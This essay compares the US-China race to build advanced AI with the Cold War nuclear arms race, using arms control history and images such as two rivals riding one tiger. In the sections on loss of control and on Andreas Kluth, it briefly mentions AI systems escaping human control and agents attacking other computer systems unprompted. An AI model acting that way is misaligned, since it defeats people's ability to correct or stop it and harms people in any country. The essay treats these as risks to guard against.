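# The Cold War Analogy for AI Competition and the Image of Riding the Same Tiger

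## The nuclear arms race and the words used to describe it

Politicians, company heads and scholars often compare the competition to build advanced artificial intelligence, especially between the United States and China, with the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. The arms race ran from the last months of the Second World War to the end of the 1980s. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, calculated that governments had built some 125,000 nuclear warheads since 1945, about 97 percent of them American, Soviet or Russian. The two superpowers never fought each other directly, though they came close, and they later dismantled most of the warheads they had built. People who invoke this history in arguments about AI draw very different lessons from it, and the image of rivals riding the same tiger expresses one of these lessons.

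### What counts as an arms race

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up weapons, each at least partly because the other does. Arming at the same time is not enough, because countries can do so for separate reasons. In the 1890s, many launched battleship programmes at once. According to Daniel Moran's part of the encyclopedia article *Arms Race* (2018), most did so less to outbuild a rival than because their admiralties had finally settled what a modern warship should look like, though observers still called it a race.

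*Racing Towards Risk* (Caughley, 2025), a report for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, defines a nuclear arms race as a competitive build-up, by hostile states, of warheads and of the missiles, submarines and aircraft that carry them. Caughley thinks such a race is easier to define than to show that one is under way, because budgets are opaque, and accuracy and targeting matter as well as the number of weapons.

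The action-reaction model holds that each side builds up its arms mainly in response to the other. Lewis Fry Richardson gave it mathematical form in work published in 1960. In his model, how fast one side arms depends on how much its rival added in the previous period. Mild responses lead to steady growth in both arsenals, while strong ones accelerate growth until neither side can sustain it and war follows. George Downs remarks in the overview to *Arms Race* that Richardson's states have no foresight. Scholars dispute how much of the Cold War build-up the model explains.

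### From the American monopoly to the missile gap

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and for four years no other country had any. *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*, a table on the Atomic Archive website, lists only two American warheads for 1945. Stalin already knew a good deal about the American project from sympathisers inside it, and he continued his own. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, proposing international control of nuclear energy, but the plan failed because of mutual suspicion. How much the monopoly helped the United States politically is still debated. It ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb far earlier than Washington had expected.

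The hydrogen bomb came next. It gets its energy from fusing light atoms, whereas the first bombs split heavy ones, and its power has no obvious upper limit. Many of the most influential atomic scientists opposed building it. President Truman overruled them because, according to *Arms Race*, he could no longer be sure that Stalin would match any American restraint. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed soon after.

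Truman's officials expected the American nuclear lead to shrink, so they began building up conventional forces alongside their NATO allies. That proved too expensive to sustain. In January 1954 John Foster Dulles, secretary of state under President Eisenhower, announced a policy that became known as massive retaliation, under which the United States would threaten nuclear strikes on Soviet cities instead of trying to match communist armies wherever they might attack. The United States still had a large lead in 1955, with 2,422 warheads to the Soviet Union's 200.

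American planners had put their bombs on aircraft, while the Soviet Union spent little on bombers and concentrated on missiles. In 1957 it tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, which could carry a warhead from one continent to another. Few Americans took much notice until that October, when Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, went into orbit. Politicians and commentators then warned of an approaching "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Eisenhower was right not to share the panic. The Soviet programme relied on cumbersome designs and the American one quickly overtook it, so by the time President Kennedy took office in 1961, the United States was ahead in missiles.

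The episode is a good example of a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to feel safer make its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind. Fear of Soviet missiles led the Americans to build more of their own. Whatever the American motive, a planner in Moscow saw an enemy with a large and growing lead.

### Cuba and the first agreements

In October 1962 American reconnaissance aircraft photographed sites under construction in Cuba for Soviet nuclear missiles that could reach much of the United States. Historians commonly say that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, put them there partly to narrow the American nuclear lead cheaply. Kennedy placed a naval blockade around the island and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. After thirteen days Khrushchev agreed, in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to remove American missiles from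 Turkey.

The fright led the two governments to set up the "hotline", a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, in 1963. It also led them to join Britain that year in signing the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground testing remained legal, and both superpowers did a great deal of it.

The test ban is an early example of arms control, in which states that remain rivals agree to limit weapons or their use. Arms control requires less than disarmament, since the states need not trust each other, give up their weapons or settle their quarrel. They generally do want some form of verification, a way to check that the others are keeping the agreement.

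The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in 1972. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side for five years, and the other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, restricted defences against missiles. Caughley dates the first slowing of the race to these talks, by which time both governments had recognised that a bigger arsenal added no security if the other side was enlarging its own. This is only partly true for warheads, because the freeze applied to launchers while engineers in both countries were learning to mount several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. The Soviet stockpile doubled from 19,235 warheads in 1975 to 38,582 in 1985.

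### The case for mutual vulnerability

The treaty on missile defence was based on the idea that each country would be safer if it left its own population exposed to the other's missiles, which many people have found perverse.

Mutual assured destruction means that each side could destroy the other even after being struck first. The superpowers reached this point by about the end of the 1960s. Both kept missiles in hardened underground silos and on submarines at sea, so no attacker could expect to find and destroy them all at once.

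Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles with one warhead apiece, and one side fires everything at the other's missiles and destroys nine in ten. The victim still has 100 warheads, enough to devastate 100 cities. No war aim is worth that, so a government that can work out the result beforehand has no reason to attack. Nor does either government have to rush to fire in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons. Strategists call this condition, in which neither side gains by striking first, strategic stability.

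A defence that stops nine out of ten incoming warheads is worth most to the side that attacks first. Against a full salvo of 1,000 it is close to useless, since 100 get through. If a first strike has left the rival with only 100 warheads, ten get through. That is still a catastrophe, but a leader who believed war was coming anyway might prefer it to being hit by 100. The leader on the other side could do the same calculation and would have a motive to shoot first. The defence also gives the rival a reason to build more warheads until enough would get through again, and strategists generally reckoned that warheads and decoys cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them.

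Some writers therefore add a second requirement for strategic stability, that neither side should gain by building more weapons. The 1970s, when Soviet warheads were multiplying, look much less stable under both requirements than under the first alone.

When Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense, presented the argument against defences to the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, Kosygin rejected it. He thought that defending one's people was moral and that offensive weapons were the ones to limit. Five years later his government accepted a treaty that allowed each country two defended sites with at most 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut the two sites to one.

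President Reagan reopened the question in 1983 with the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a partly space-based shield that would make nuclear missiles useless. Supporters saw it as a way to stop living under permanent threat of annihilation, while Soviet leaders saw it as possible cover for a first strike. Nobody built the shield, but the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to pursue more modest defences.

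Mutual vulnerability also depends on sane leaders and working machinery. Caughley lists accidents, miscalculation and design flaws among the ways a nuclear build-up could still end in an explosion, and no balance of forces removes these risks.

### The peak and the cuts

According to Caughley, the American arsenal peaked at about 31,000 weapons in 1967, and the Soviet arsenal peaked almost two decades later, at an estimated 40,000 in 1986. In the table below, the numbers up to 1995 come from *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*. The 2026 numbers come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, which Kristensen, Korda and colleagues published in 2025 and have since updated to the beginning of 2026. These 2026 numbers exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

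| Year | United States | Soviet Union / Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,144 |
| 1985 | 23,368 | 38,582 |
| 1995 | 10,904 | 18,179 |
| 2026 | 3,700 | 4,400 |

Including retired warheads, the 2026 totals are 5,042 for the United States and 5,420 for Russia. The Russian numbers are much less certain. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, recently put the Russian arsenal at about 4,600 warheads, up to 2,000 of them for use within a theatre of war. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), this was the first such figure from the US government in more than three decades.

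The reductions began with a change in the political climate. Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, declared in Geneva in November 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In December 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished a class of land-based missiles and set up checks on compliance. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

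The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 then capped each side at 6,000 deployed warheads, and the Moscow Treaty of 2002 lowered the cap to between 1,700 and 2,200, according to State of the USA's *the state of our nuclear stock*. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. These limits covered long-range weapons ready for use, so they are much lower than the totals in the table, which also include short-range weapons and warheads in storage.

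The world total of nuclear warheads, including retired ones, fell from roughly 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 at the beginning of 2026. The overwhelming majority of that decline happened in the 1990s, as Kristensen and colleagues point out, although officials like to credit more recent treaties. They also warn against comparing today's numbers with those of the 1950s, because modern forces are vastly more capable. The total keeps falling only because the United States and Russia are still dismantling weapons they retired long ago, while the number available for use has started to rise. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, put that number at about 9,745 in January 2026, some 130 more than a year earlier.

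### Nuclear arms control since February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty has replaced it. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 and the United States had responded with countermeasures, although both promised to stay within the numerical limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the central limits for one more year. The offer did not include verification, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes. President Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied.

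*New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes what each government said next. Trump called for a new and improved treaty. His under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, wanted any successor to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including the short-range ones that New START left out, and to address China's growing arsenal. He added that the United States had warheads in storage that it could deploy if the president decided to. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, told parliament that Russia would observe the old limits for as long as the United States did. China refused to join disarmament talks "at this stage" and said that the two largest nuclear powers should cut first. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 620 warheads.

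The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, stresses that along with the ceilings, the two sides lost shared information about each other's forces and a standing commission in which they could talk. It expects worst-case planning to take their place. According to *Sadites, troika!* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Moscow and Washington are without arms control treaties, tacit understandings or negotiations towards new ones for the first time since the 1970s. Lavrov's conditional promise does not change that, since it binds only Russia.

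Some Cold War safeguards remain in force, including a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. The United States and Russia also notify each other of certain missile launches and run round-the-clock risk reduction centres, which the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests extending to China. Such measures help prevent misunderstandings but do not limit any country's arsenal.

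On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Their declaration repeated the sentence that a nuclear war cannot be won, which Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) dismissed as a recycled vow. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, saw no grounds to say that formal talks would begin, either with Washington alone or among the three countries, according to Kommersant's *Ryabkov* (2026). A week after the summit the Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov said that diplomats would keep working but that nobody had yet scheduled separate three-way consultations on nuclear risks, according to the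 news agency Bashinform's *Ushakov* (2026).

### Terms from the debate over AI

The debate over AI has added terms of its own, such as "general-purpose technology," which means a technology used across the whole economy, as opposed to a single weapon. Electricity is one example, since armies, hospitals and bakeries all use it.

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work. Writers who expect it often ask whether the first country or company to build it would gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. Another worry is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system they have built. This worry applies regardless of the builder's nationality.

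Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between nations that one of them will win. People can talk this way whether or not the countries are building AI in response to each other.

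## What it means to say that rivals are riding the same tiger

Someone riding a tiger can't steer it and would like to stop, but thinks it safer to carry on because getting off would leave them within the tiger's reach. Saying that two rivals are riding the same tiger adds that they share one danger. It is unclear who first used that exact phrase about an arms race. The image of riding a tiger has a long history, most of it unrelated to weapons.

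### The tiger before the arms race

DigMandarin's *Tiger Stories and Idioms in Chinese* translates the Chinese idiom *qi hu nan xia* word for word as "ride tiger difficult to dismount." The idiom describes anyone who has started something and cannot back out. Cooper (2016), in *Chinese practice*, gives the example of a man who offered to take friends to the Grand Canyon although he cannot drive.

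Cooper traces the idiom to a line by the eighth-century poet Li Bai about someone on a tiger who does not dare to get off. 5000yan's *骑虎难下 (Riding a Tiger, Hard to Dismount)* gives another account, which starts with a revolt some four centuries earlier, when two generals seized the Chinese capital and took the emperor hostage. Wen Jiao, a provincial governor, helped raise an army against them under a senior general, Tao Kan, but it lost several battles and ran short of food. In the usual telling, Tao Kan then wanted to withdraw, and Wen Jiao argued for continuing the war by telling him that they were riding a fierce beast and could not get off halfway. They stayed and won.

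The proverb reached English through missionaries and dictionary makers. Doyle (2013), in *Ancient wisdom, or my own?*, and other members of the American Dialect Society's mailing list discussed four versions from the 1870s. In a handbook of 1872, dismounting is impossible. In a dictionary of 1873 the rider "cannot dismount", and in another of 1874 he needs "great skill" to do it. The version in the *Yale Book of Quotations*, "He who rides a tiger is afraid to dismount", comes from William Scarborough's *A Collection of Chinese Proverbs* (1875). These differences matter for arms races because a government that is only afraid to disarm is in a better position than one that cannot.

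Europeans already had a similar proverb about a person holding a wolf by the ears, who is in trouble whether he holds on or lets go. Cooper traces it to the Roman playwright Terence. Doyle thinks that "holding a tiger by the tail", which English speakers were using by the 1850s, may descend from it. Unlike these two sayings, the image of riding a tiger also implies that the animal takes the person wherever it goes.

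Winston Churchill wrote that the dictators of the 1930s rode tigers they dared not dismount, and that "the tigers are getting hungry". The line appeared in the *Evening Standard* on 11 November 1937, according to WIST's *Quotations by*. It is about how tyrants keep power, but Churchill did not explain what the tigers were, and with Germany rearming, his readers may well have thought of war. Harry Truman compared being president to riding a tiger in his 1956 memoirs, writing that "a man has to keep on riding or be swallowed".

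John F. Kennedy used the image in his inaugural address in January 1961, in a passage welcoming newly independent states. He hoped they would defend their own freedom and reminded them that people who sought power "by riding the back of the tiger ended up inside". Early (2026), in *How, After World War II, Vietnam Became the Graveyard of Empires*, suggests Kennedy might have been thinking of Cuba, Ghana, Laos or Indonesia. Kennedy discussed the arms race elsewhere in the speech but did not use the image there.

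George Ball, under secretary of state to President Johnson, came closer. In October 1964 he sent three senior colleagues a memorandum with four options for Vietnam. The Office of the Historian's *370. Editorial Note* lists them as carrying on as before, taking over the war, bombing the North, and working for a political settlement, which was Ball's choice. Ball later said that Robert McNamara treated the paper "like a poisonous snake" (White, 2007, *George Ball's Dissent in the 1960s*). He told an interviewer for the Boston public broadcaster WGBH that he had also warned Johnson that the president would lose control as the war escalated. Each American move would provoke another from the other side, leaving the United States "in effect riding a tiger". Ball wanted Johnson to find a way out while he still could.

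Ball had earlier used much the same logic to argue for pressing on. In August 1963 he wanted Washington to support a coup against South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, and told hesitant colleagues that they were "already beyond the point of no return". White thinks that Ball, by encouraging the plotters, helped entangle the United States in the war he later opposed.

Ball was talking about troops and bombing in a particular war, so even his tiger image doesn't quite describe an arms race, though the exchange of moves he described is very much like one. Mao Zedong's "paper tiger" is a different image. He used it for the atomic bomb and for American power, meaning that they looked terrifying but were weaker than they looked.

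### Metta Spencer's nuclear tigers

Spencer (2017), the editor of *Peace Magazine*, applies the image to nuclear weapons in *Riding the Nuclear Tiger*. She describes American and Russian military analysts as "all riding tigers". In her view, neither country exactly wants its arsenal, and keeping it is enormously dangerous, but both are more afraid of giving it up.

Spencer uses the security dilemma to explain how they got there. The Americans built the bomb because they wrongly believed that Hitler was building one, and the Soviets built theirs because they suspected that they were a target. McNamara then justified keeping such weapons with the doctrine of mutual assured destruction. An official who believes in it must also believe that disarmament would be terribly dangerous. Spencer calls such officials "professional nuclearites", and she pities them more than anyone else in the story.

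She also claims that American and Russian enmity has always been about mistrust over nuclear weapons, never about incompatible interests. This is hard to accept, because the two governments quarrelled bitterly over Germany and Eastern Europe and would have had reasons to fear each other even without nuclear weapons.

Spencer takes a method for getting the riders off the tiger from the psychologist Charles Osgood, who called it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, or GRIT. One government announces a friendly step in advance, without bargaining over it, and continues only if the other does something comparable. It keeps a minimum deterrent throughout. According to Spencer, Kennedy tried this in 1963. He suspended American nuclear tests in the atmosphere, Khrushchev suspended Soviet ones and stopped producing bombers, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty followed. The experiment ended with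 Kennedy's death. Spencer concedes that it was risky, since Khrushchev soon lost power and reassuring an enemy can look like weakness.

At Reykjavik in 1986, Gorbachev proposed to Reagan that they get off their tigers by abolishing their nuclear arsenals. Reagan was tempted but also wanted to build his missile shield, and they went home without an agreement, to the relief of their advisers. Spencer still hopes for total disarmament, with verification and negotiations that include every member of the United Nations, and she assures the nuclearites that their tigers are "bored old animals" that will not bite.

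That hopeful ending weakens the image. If the tigers do not bite, their riders were never in danger, yet Spencer has spent several pages explaining how much danger everyone is in. Part of the difficulty is that the dangers of keeping nuclear weapons and of giving them up have different sources. A warhead can explode by accident while its owner has it, but it does no further harm once dismantled. After disarming, a government fears the other country's warheads and may also fear its own citizens. Spencer's friends tell her that Russians would regard anyone who campaigned for a complete ban as a traitor.

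### What the image claims

An argument that rivals are riding a tiger must first show that getting off is dangerous. The Cold War best fits the 1874 version of the proverb, the one about great skill. The superpowers dismantled most of their warheads without either attacking the other, so extensive disarmament was possible. But both kept enough weapons to retaliate, so their experience is little evidence of whether they could have safely gone from a few thousand warheads to none.

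Staying on must also be dangerous, and the image fits better if the danger grows with time, as it does with Churchill's hungry tigers. Growing danger is easily confused with the way a small, constant risk adds up. If the chance of a nuclear war were 1 percent each year (an invented number), the chance of at least one war in fifty years would be about 40 percent. This alone is a good reason to want to get off eventually, but the riders would have a reason to hurry only if each year were more dangerous than the last. Believers in strategic stability would say that the risk fell once both sides could retaliate after a first strike.

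The claim that the rider does not steer is harder to assess. Ball told Johnson, borrowing a phrase from the poet Ralph Waldo Emerson, that events were getting into the saddle. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the first atomic bombs, similarly told the *New York Times* in 1984 that once the weapon existed, it had "its own motion that could not be stopped" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arms Race Quotes*). But Truman chose to build the hydrogen bomb, and a leader who blames the tiger for such a decision is making an excuse.

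In a weaker and more plausible version, leaders make real choices, but each choice changes what the rival does next, and after enough rounds nobody is in the situation they wanted. Early thinks that people who ride tigers always overestimate their control. He adds that a rider controls the tiger better from its back than from the ground, and every government with a large arsenal believes roughly the same thing.

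The image of riding a tiger doesn't settle whether to stay on, because it gives no way to measure the danger of riding or of dismounting. Wen Jiao thought his army should keep going and Ball thought Johnson should stop. They disagreed about which danger was greater, and both could use the image to support their view.

### One tiger or two

Spencer gives each country its own tiger. If the Americans get off, they are on foot while the Russians are still mounted, so each side waits for the other to go first. A Russian fall would not necessarily hurt the Americans and might even please them. Each rider also has reason to want the stronger tiger. The fear of a missile gap fit this image, since nobody in Washington thought a Soviet failure to build missiles would be bad for America.

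When two rivals ride the same tiger, a rider who jumps off loses what little influence he had and is no safer, because the tiger is still there with his rival on its back. If one falls, the tiger may turn on both. Sitting in front gives little advantage. Each rider therefore has a selfish reason to want the other to be competent and calm, even though they are rivals.

Some Cold War behaviour makes sense only on this second picture. The hotline was worth having because a misunderstanding in either capital could have killed people in both. Reagan and Gorbachev treated nuclear war itself as a shared threat when they said it "cannot be won". Each superpower had its own arsenal, but both faced the same risk of war, so in a sense they were riding separate tigers as well as a shared one.

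The two pictures lead to different policies. Rivals on separate tigers mostly need assurance that the other is really getting off, so they need verification and a deterrent to fall back on. Rivals on the same tiger also benefit from making the ride less dangerous, by preventing accidents and telling the other side how to prevent them. A government might do this even while trying to win.

Whether China and the United States are riding one tiger or two with AI depends on which danger one fears. People who worry about either country gaining a military advantage see two tigers, because the danger is that each country will use its own AI against the other. But a runaway system could harm people in both countries, whichever had been ahead, so those who worry about loss of control see a single tiger.

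### Scorpions, apes and gasoline

In 1953, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, compared the United States and the Soviet Union to "two scorpions in a bottle". Each could kill the other, but only at the risk of its own life. The danger is an attack, and the remedy is for both scorpions to hold still. Neither can get out of the bottle, but their situation does not worsen with time. People who trust mutual assured destruction can accept this picture without much discomfort.

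Kluth recalls in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* that game theorists often paired the scorpions with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which police question two arrested people separately. Both would be better off if both stayed silent than if both betrayed each other, but each does better by betraying, whatever the other does. The pairing is loose, because a prisoner gains by betraying his partner, while a scorpion that stings may well die. The puzzle is a better model of the decision to build one more weapon than of the decision to use it. It also resembles the two-tiger picture, in which each side prefers to stay mounted whatever the other does.

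Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official who later became President Carter's chief arms control negotiator, used a different image. In a 1975 article in *Foreign Policy*, he compared the superpowers to two apes on a treadmill, each running because the other was. The apes mostly waste their effort, and either can step off without much risk, so Warnke proposed that the United States hold back first and see whether the Soviet Union did the same. This works only if the two sides are really copying each other. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter denied that they were, and an article in War on the Rocks makes a related objection today, that the United States is not the main cause of the Chinese and Russian nuclear build-ups.

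The astronomer Carl Sagan offered a much more frightening picture on 20 November 1983, in a discussion on American television that followed *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war. He imagined two implacable enemies in a room awash in gasoline, one with nine thousand matches and the other with seven thousand, each worrying about who was ahead. Today in Science History, which transcribed his words from a recording, notes that he is often misquoted as saying that the enemies stand waist deep and have three matches and five. The larger numbers suit his argument better, because he thought that both arsenals were far bigger than deterrence required and that comparing them was therefore absurd. He wanted to "reduce the matches and to clean up the gasoline".

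Of all these images, Sagan's is the closest to the shared tiger. The gasoline surrounds both enemies, and one of them can throw away all his matches and still burn. Unlike the tiger, though, the image includes no danger in stopping. Giving up matches hurts neither man, at least until one has none left and the other notices that he alone can threaten a fire.

Thomas Schelling, an economist and one of the founders of nuclear strategy, was interested in this kind of threat. Kluth credits him with his own version of the gasoline room, in which neither adversary can credibly threaten to strike a match, since he would burn too. But either can behave recklessly enough to make an accident more likely and hope that the other gives in first. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". A government in a crisis may therefore see the shared danger as a way to bargain, rather than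 as a reason to clear the room, as Sagan did.

This bargaining matches the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. If one swerves, the other wins. If both swerve, neither wins and neither dies, and if neither swerves, they crash. The danger is that each holds on too long hoping the other will yield, and the remedy is for one of them to swerve and lose some pride. A driver who knows that the other will not swerve should therefore swerve himself, whereas a rider on Spencer's tigers who knows that the other will stay on concludes that he should stay on too. It is therefore worth finding out which situation a government thinks it is in before advising it to be brave or sensible.

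### Andreas Kluth on AI

Kluth, a columnist for Bloomberg Opinion, applied several of these images to AI in 2026. The scorpions, or prisoners, can be companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or the United States and China. All of them would be safer if they slowed down together and gave regulators time to catch up, as the head of Anthropic has urged, but each must assume the others might cheat. The two countries keep going because President Trump believes the United States is slightly ahead and sees no reason to slow down, while China, slightly behind, would lose if it eased off.

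Kluth nonetheless finds the image of the scorpions too comforting. Rational players who meet repeatedly in the Prisoner's Dilemma can reach a stable outcome, and he thinks deterrence did this for the superpowers, but AI changes from month to month. He prefers the gasoline room and Chicken, and in his version the matches light themselves and build more matches. Companies are building AI agents that attack other computer systems without anyone telling them to, and such agents have begun to help build their successors.

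The game of chicken fits this danger less well than Kluth suggests. In chicken, there is no crash if one driver swerves. But if the crash stands for an AI system that escapes human control, one country can still cause it after the other has swerved. The rivals are like two riders on one tiger because neither becomes safe by getting off alone.

Kluth illustrates the threat to the whole species with Kennedy's warning to the United Nations that every man, woman and child lived under "a nuclear sword of Damocles" that accident, miscalculation or madness could bring down at any moment. Kluth finds some hope in this warning because treaties on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons followed. He would like AI rivals to slow down together, check each other's compliance and coordinate their regulation.

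He would also like the United States and China to play a different game, the Stag Hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together and eat well for a long time, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the other gets nothing. The stag stands for cures for diseases and the other benefits of AI, which could be far larger than those of nuclear power. This is a welcome addition because the images of scorpions and tigers leave out AI's benefits. But two countries are in a Stag Hunt only if each would rather share the stag than have the rabbit. A government that expects to get all the benefits by developing AI first is not in one, and somebody would have to change its mind about what it can win before asking it to cooperate.

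Kluth thinks that the old images no longer fit when AI models themselves become players. The scorpions and drivers stood for people dealing with a technology that had no aims, and he doubts that AI shares the human instinct to avoid catastrophe. He does not mention tigers, but a tiger suits this worry quite well, since it has an appetite and does not care about its riders' plans. Kluth concludes that people should keep a human in the loop and go no faster than human speed. A country that took this advice when its rival did not would still be exposed to the rival's AI systems.

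## The view that AI competition is a race to be won

Many American politicians and executives think that the United States beat the Soviet Union by moving faster, and that it should now beat China in AI the same way. They see losing as the main danger of a race. Since 2017 they have cited several Cold War episodes to make this case, sometimes more than one in the same sentence.

### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls

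In July 2017 China's government published a plan to catch up in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become a global leader by 2030. Dean Garfield, who ran an American technology trade association, described the mood in Washington as "hysteria", according to the Brookings Institution's *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, thought that a country announcing it would do whatever it took to surpass the United States was bound to get a response. People in Washington were soon invoking the Cold War almost daily and calling AI competition an arms race.

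The comparison to the space race appeared just as early. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described the AI contest as at least as consequential as the one in space. The journalist Yi-Ling Liu recounts this in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 Transformer investigation into where the race story came from.

In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. Some of its officials came to worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They thought it might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would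 dominate permanently. Axios journalists later wrote that every private briefing they had with Biden's senior officials returned to the subject of China, according to Transformer.

### A Manhattan Project and a Sputnik moment

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The original Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort that produced the first atomic bombs. The proposal is the first recommendation in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved. The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and wanted the project to have the Pentagon's top priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill its orders first. The report defines AGI as systems that would "surpass the sharpest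 human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence.

Advocates of speed got their best-known example two months later, on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that competed with the best American ones and seemed to need far less computing power. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment" (Fortune, 2025), and Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, repeated the comparison on the Senate floor. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) reports that Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips for advanced AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call and told American industry to concentrate on "competing to win" (Meyer, 2025).

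David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, thought DeepSeek's R1 model proved the president right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI safety. He wrote that the order would have "hamstrung" American companies without any guarantee that China would follow suit, according to Energy Daily. But Trump revoked the order the same day DeepSeek released R1, and the model seems to have surprised his administration, so it is very unlikely to have been his reason.

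Rampell (2025), an investor at Andreessen's firm, gave a hopeful version of the Sputnik story in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*. Rampell recalled that the satellite did little except beep. The beeps frightened the United States into an expensive crash programme that put men on the Moon by 1969 and began decades of American dominance in science and engineering.

This is true, but the same fright also produced the false alarm over a missile gap. An important difference between R1 and Sputnik is that the Soviet Union launched its satellite on its own rocket, whereas DeepSeek trained R1 on chips that Nvidia had weakened so that it could sell them in China under American export controls. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* rejects the Sputnik comparison but still describes a race, calling the model a new chapter in it.

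### The Action Plan and after

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which begins by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The administration proposed to remove regulations that slow AI companies, build data centres faster and export American chips, models and software. It also wanted to steer federal AI funding away from states with "burdensome" AI laws. At the launch, Sacks told reporters that "we want the United States to win that race", according to AFP's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance* (2025).

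The plan does include some safety measures. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), AGORA's copy of the text, proposes research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and more testing of their reliability. The main reason it gives for the research is that armed forces cannot make full use of systems whose behaviour they can't predict, so safety research appears here as a way of competing.

This rhetoric continued into 2026. That spring Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI regulation. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". By the autumn the administration was discussing AI with China, in a dialogue the White House labelled "superintelligence", and Trump and Xi expected to continue it in Shenzhen in November,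 according to Liu and Widder. A government can keep racing while it talks to its rival, as both superpowers did during the Cold War.

### The argument for speed

The case for racing depends on four claims: that AI will determine which countries have military and economic power, that China's government will not stop developing it, that the leading country will set the rules for everyone else, and that a country that falls behind will be unable to catch up. If all four are true, a government that slows down for the sake of safety gives its rival lasting control over the technology, including how safe it is.

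The atomic bomb is the obvious precedent for the claim about military power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a widely read 2024 essay that AI was a decisive strategic technology and that "the free world's very survival is at stake". Alexandr Wang, then the head of the AI company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country that integrates new technology into warfare fastest and most effectively wins. The precedent for economic power is the response to Sputnik, which Rampell credits with America's long lead in science. AI will plausibly matter a great deal to both kinds of power, but it is less clear that it will be decisive, since historians still debate how much the United States gained from being the only country with the bomb.

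Sacks's remark about Biden's order assumes that China will carry on regardless of what the United States does. Truman reasoned much the same way about Stalin and the hydrogen bomb. Michael Kuiken, who proposed the AGI project to his fellow commissioners, went further in an interview with Axios (2025). He had told them to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than they thought. The Soviet bomb of 1949 and Sputnik did surprise Washington, but someone who follows Kuiken's rule has no way of recognising a false alarm such as the missile gap.

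China's government might also refuse to stop even if it doesn't have the same goal. According to Transformer, its main AI blueprint does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy.

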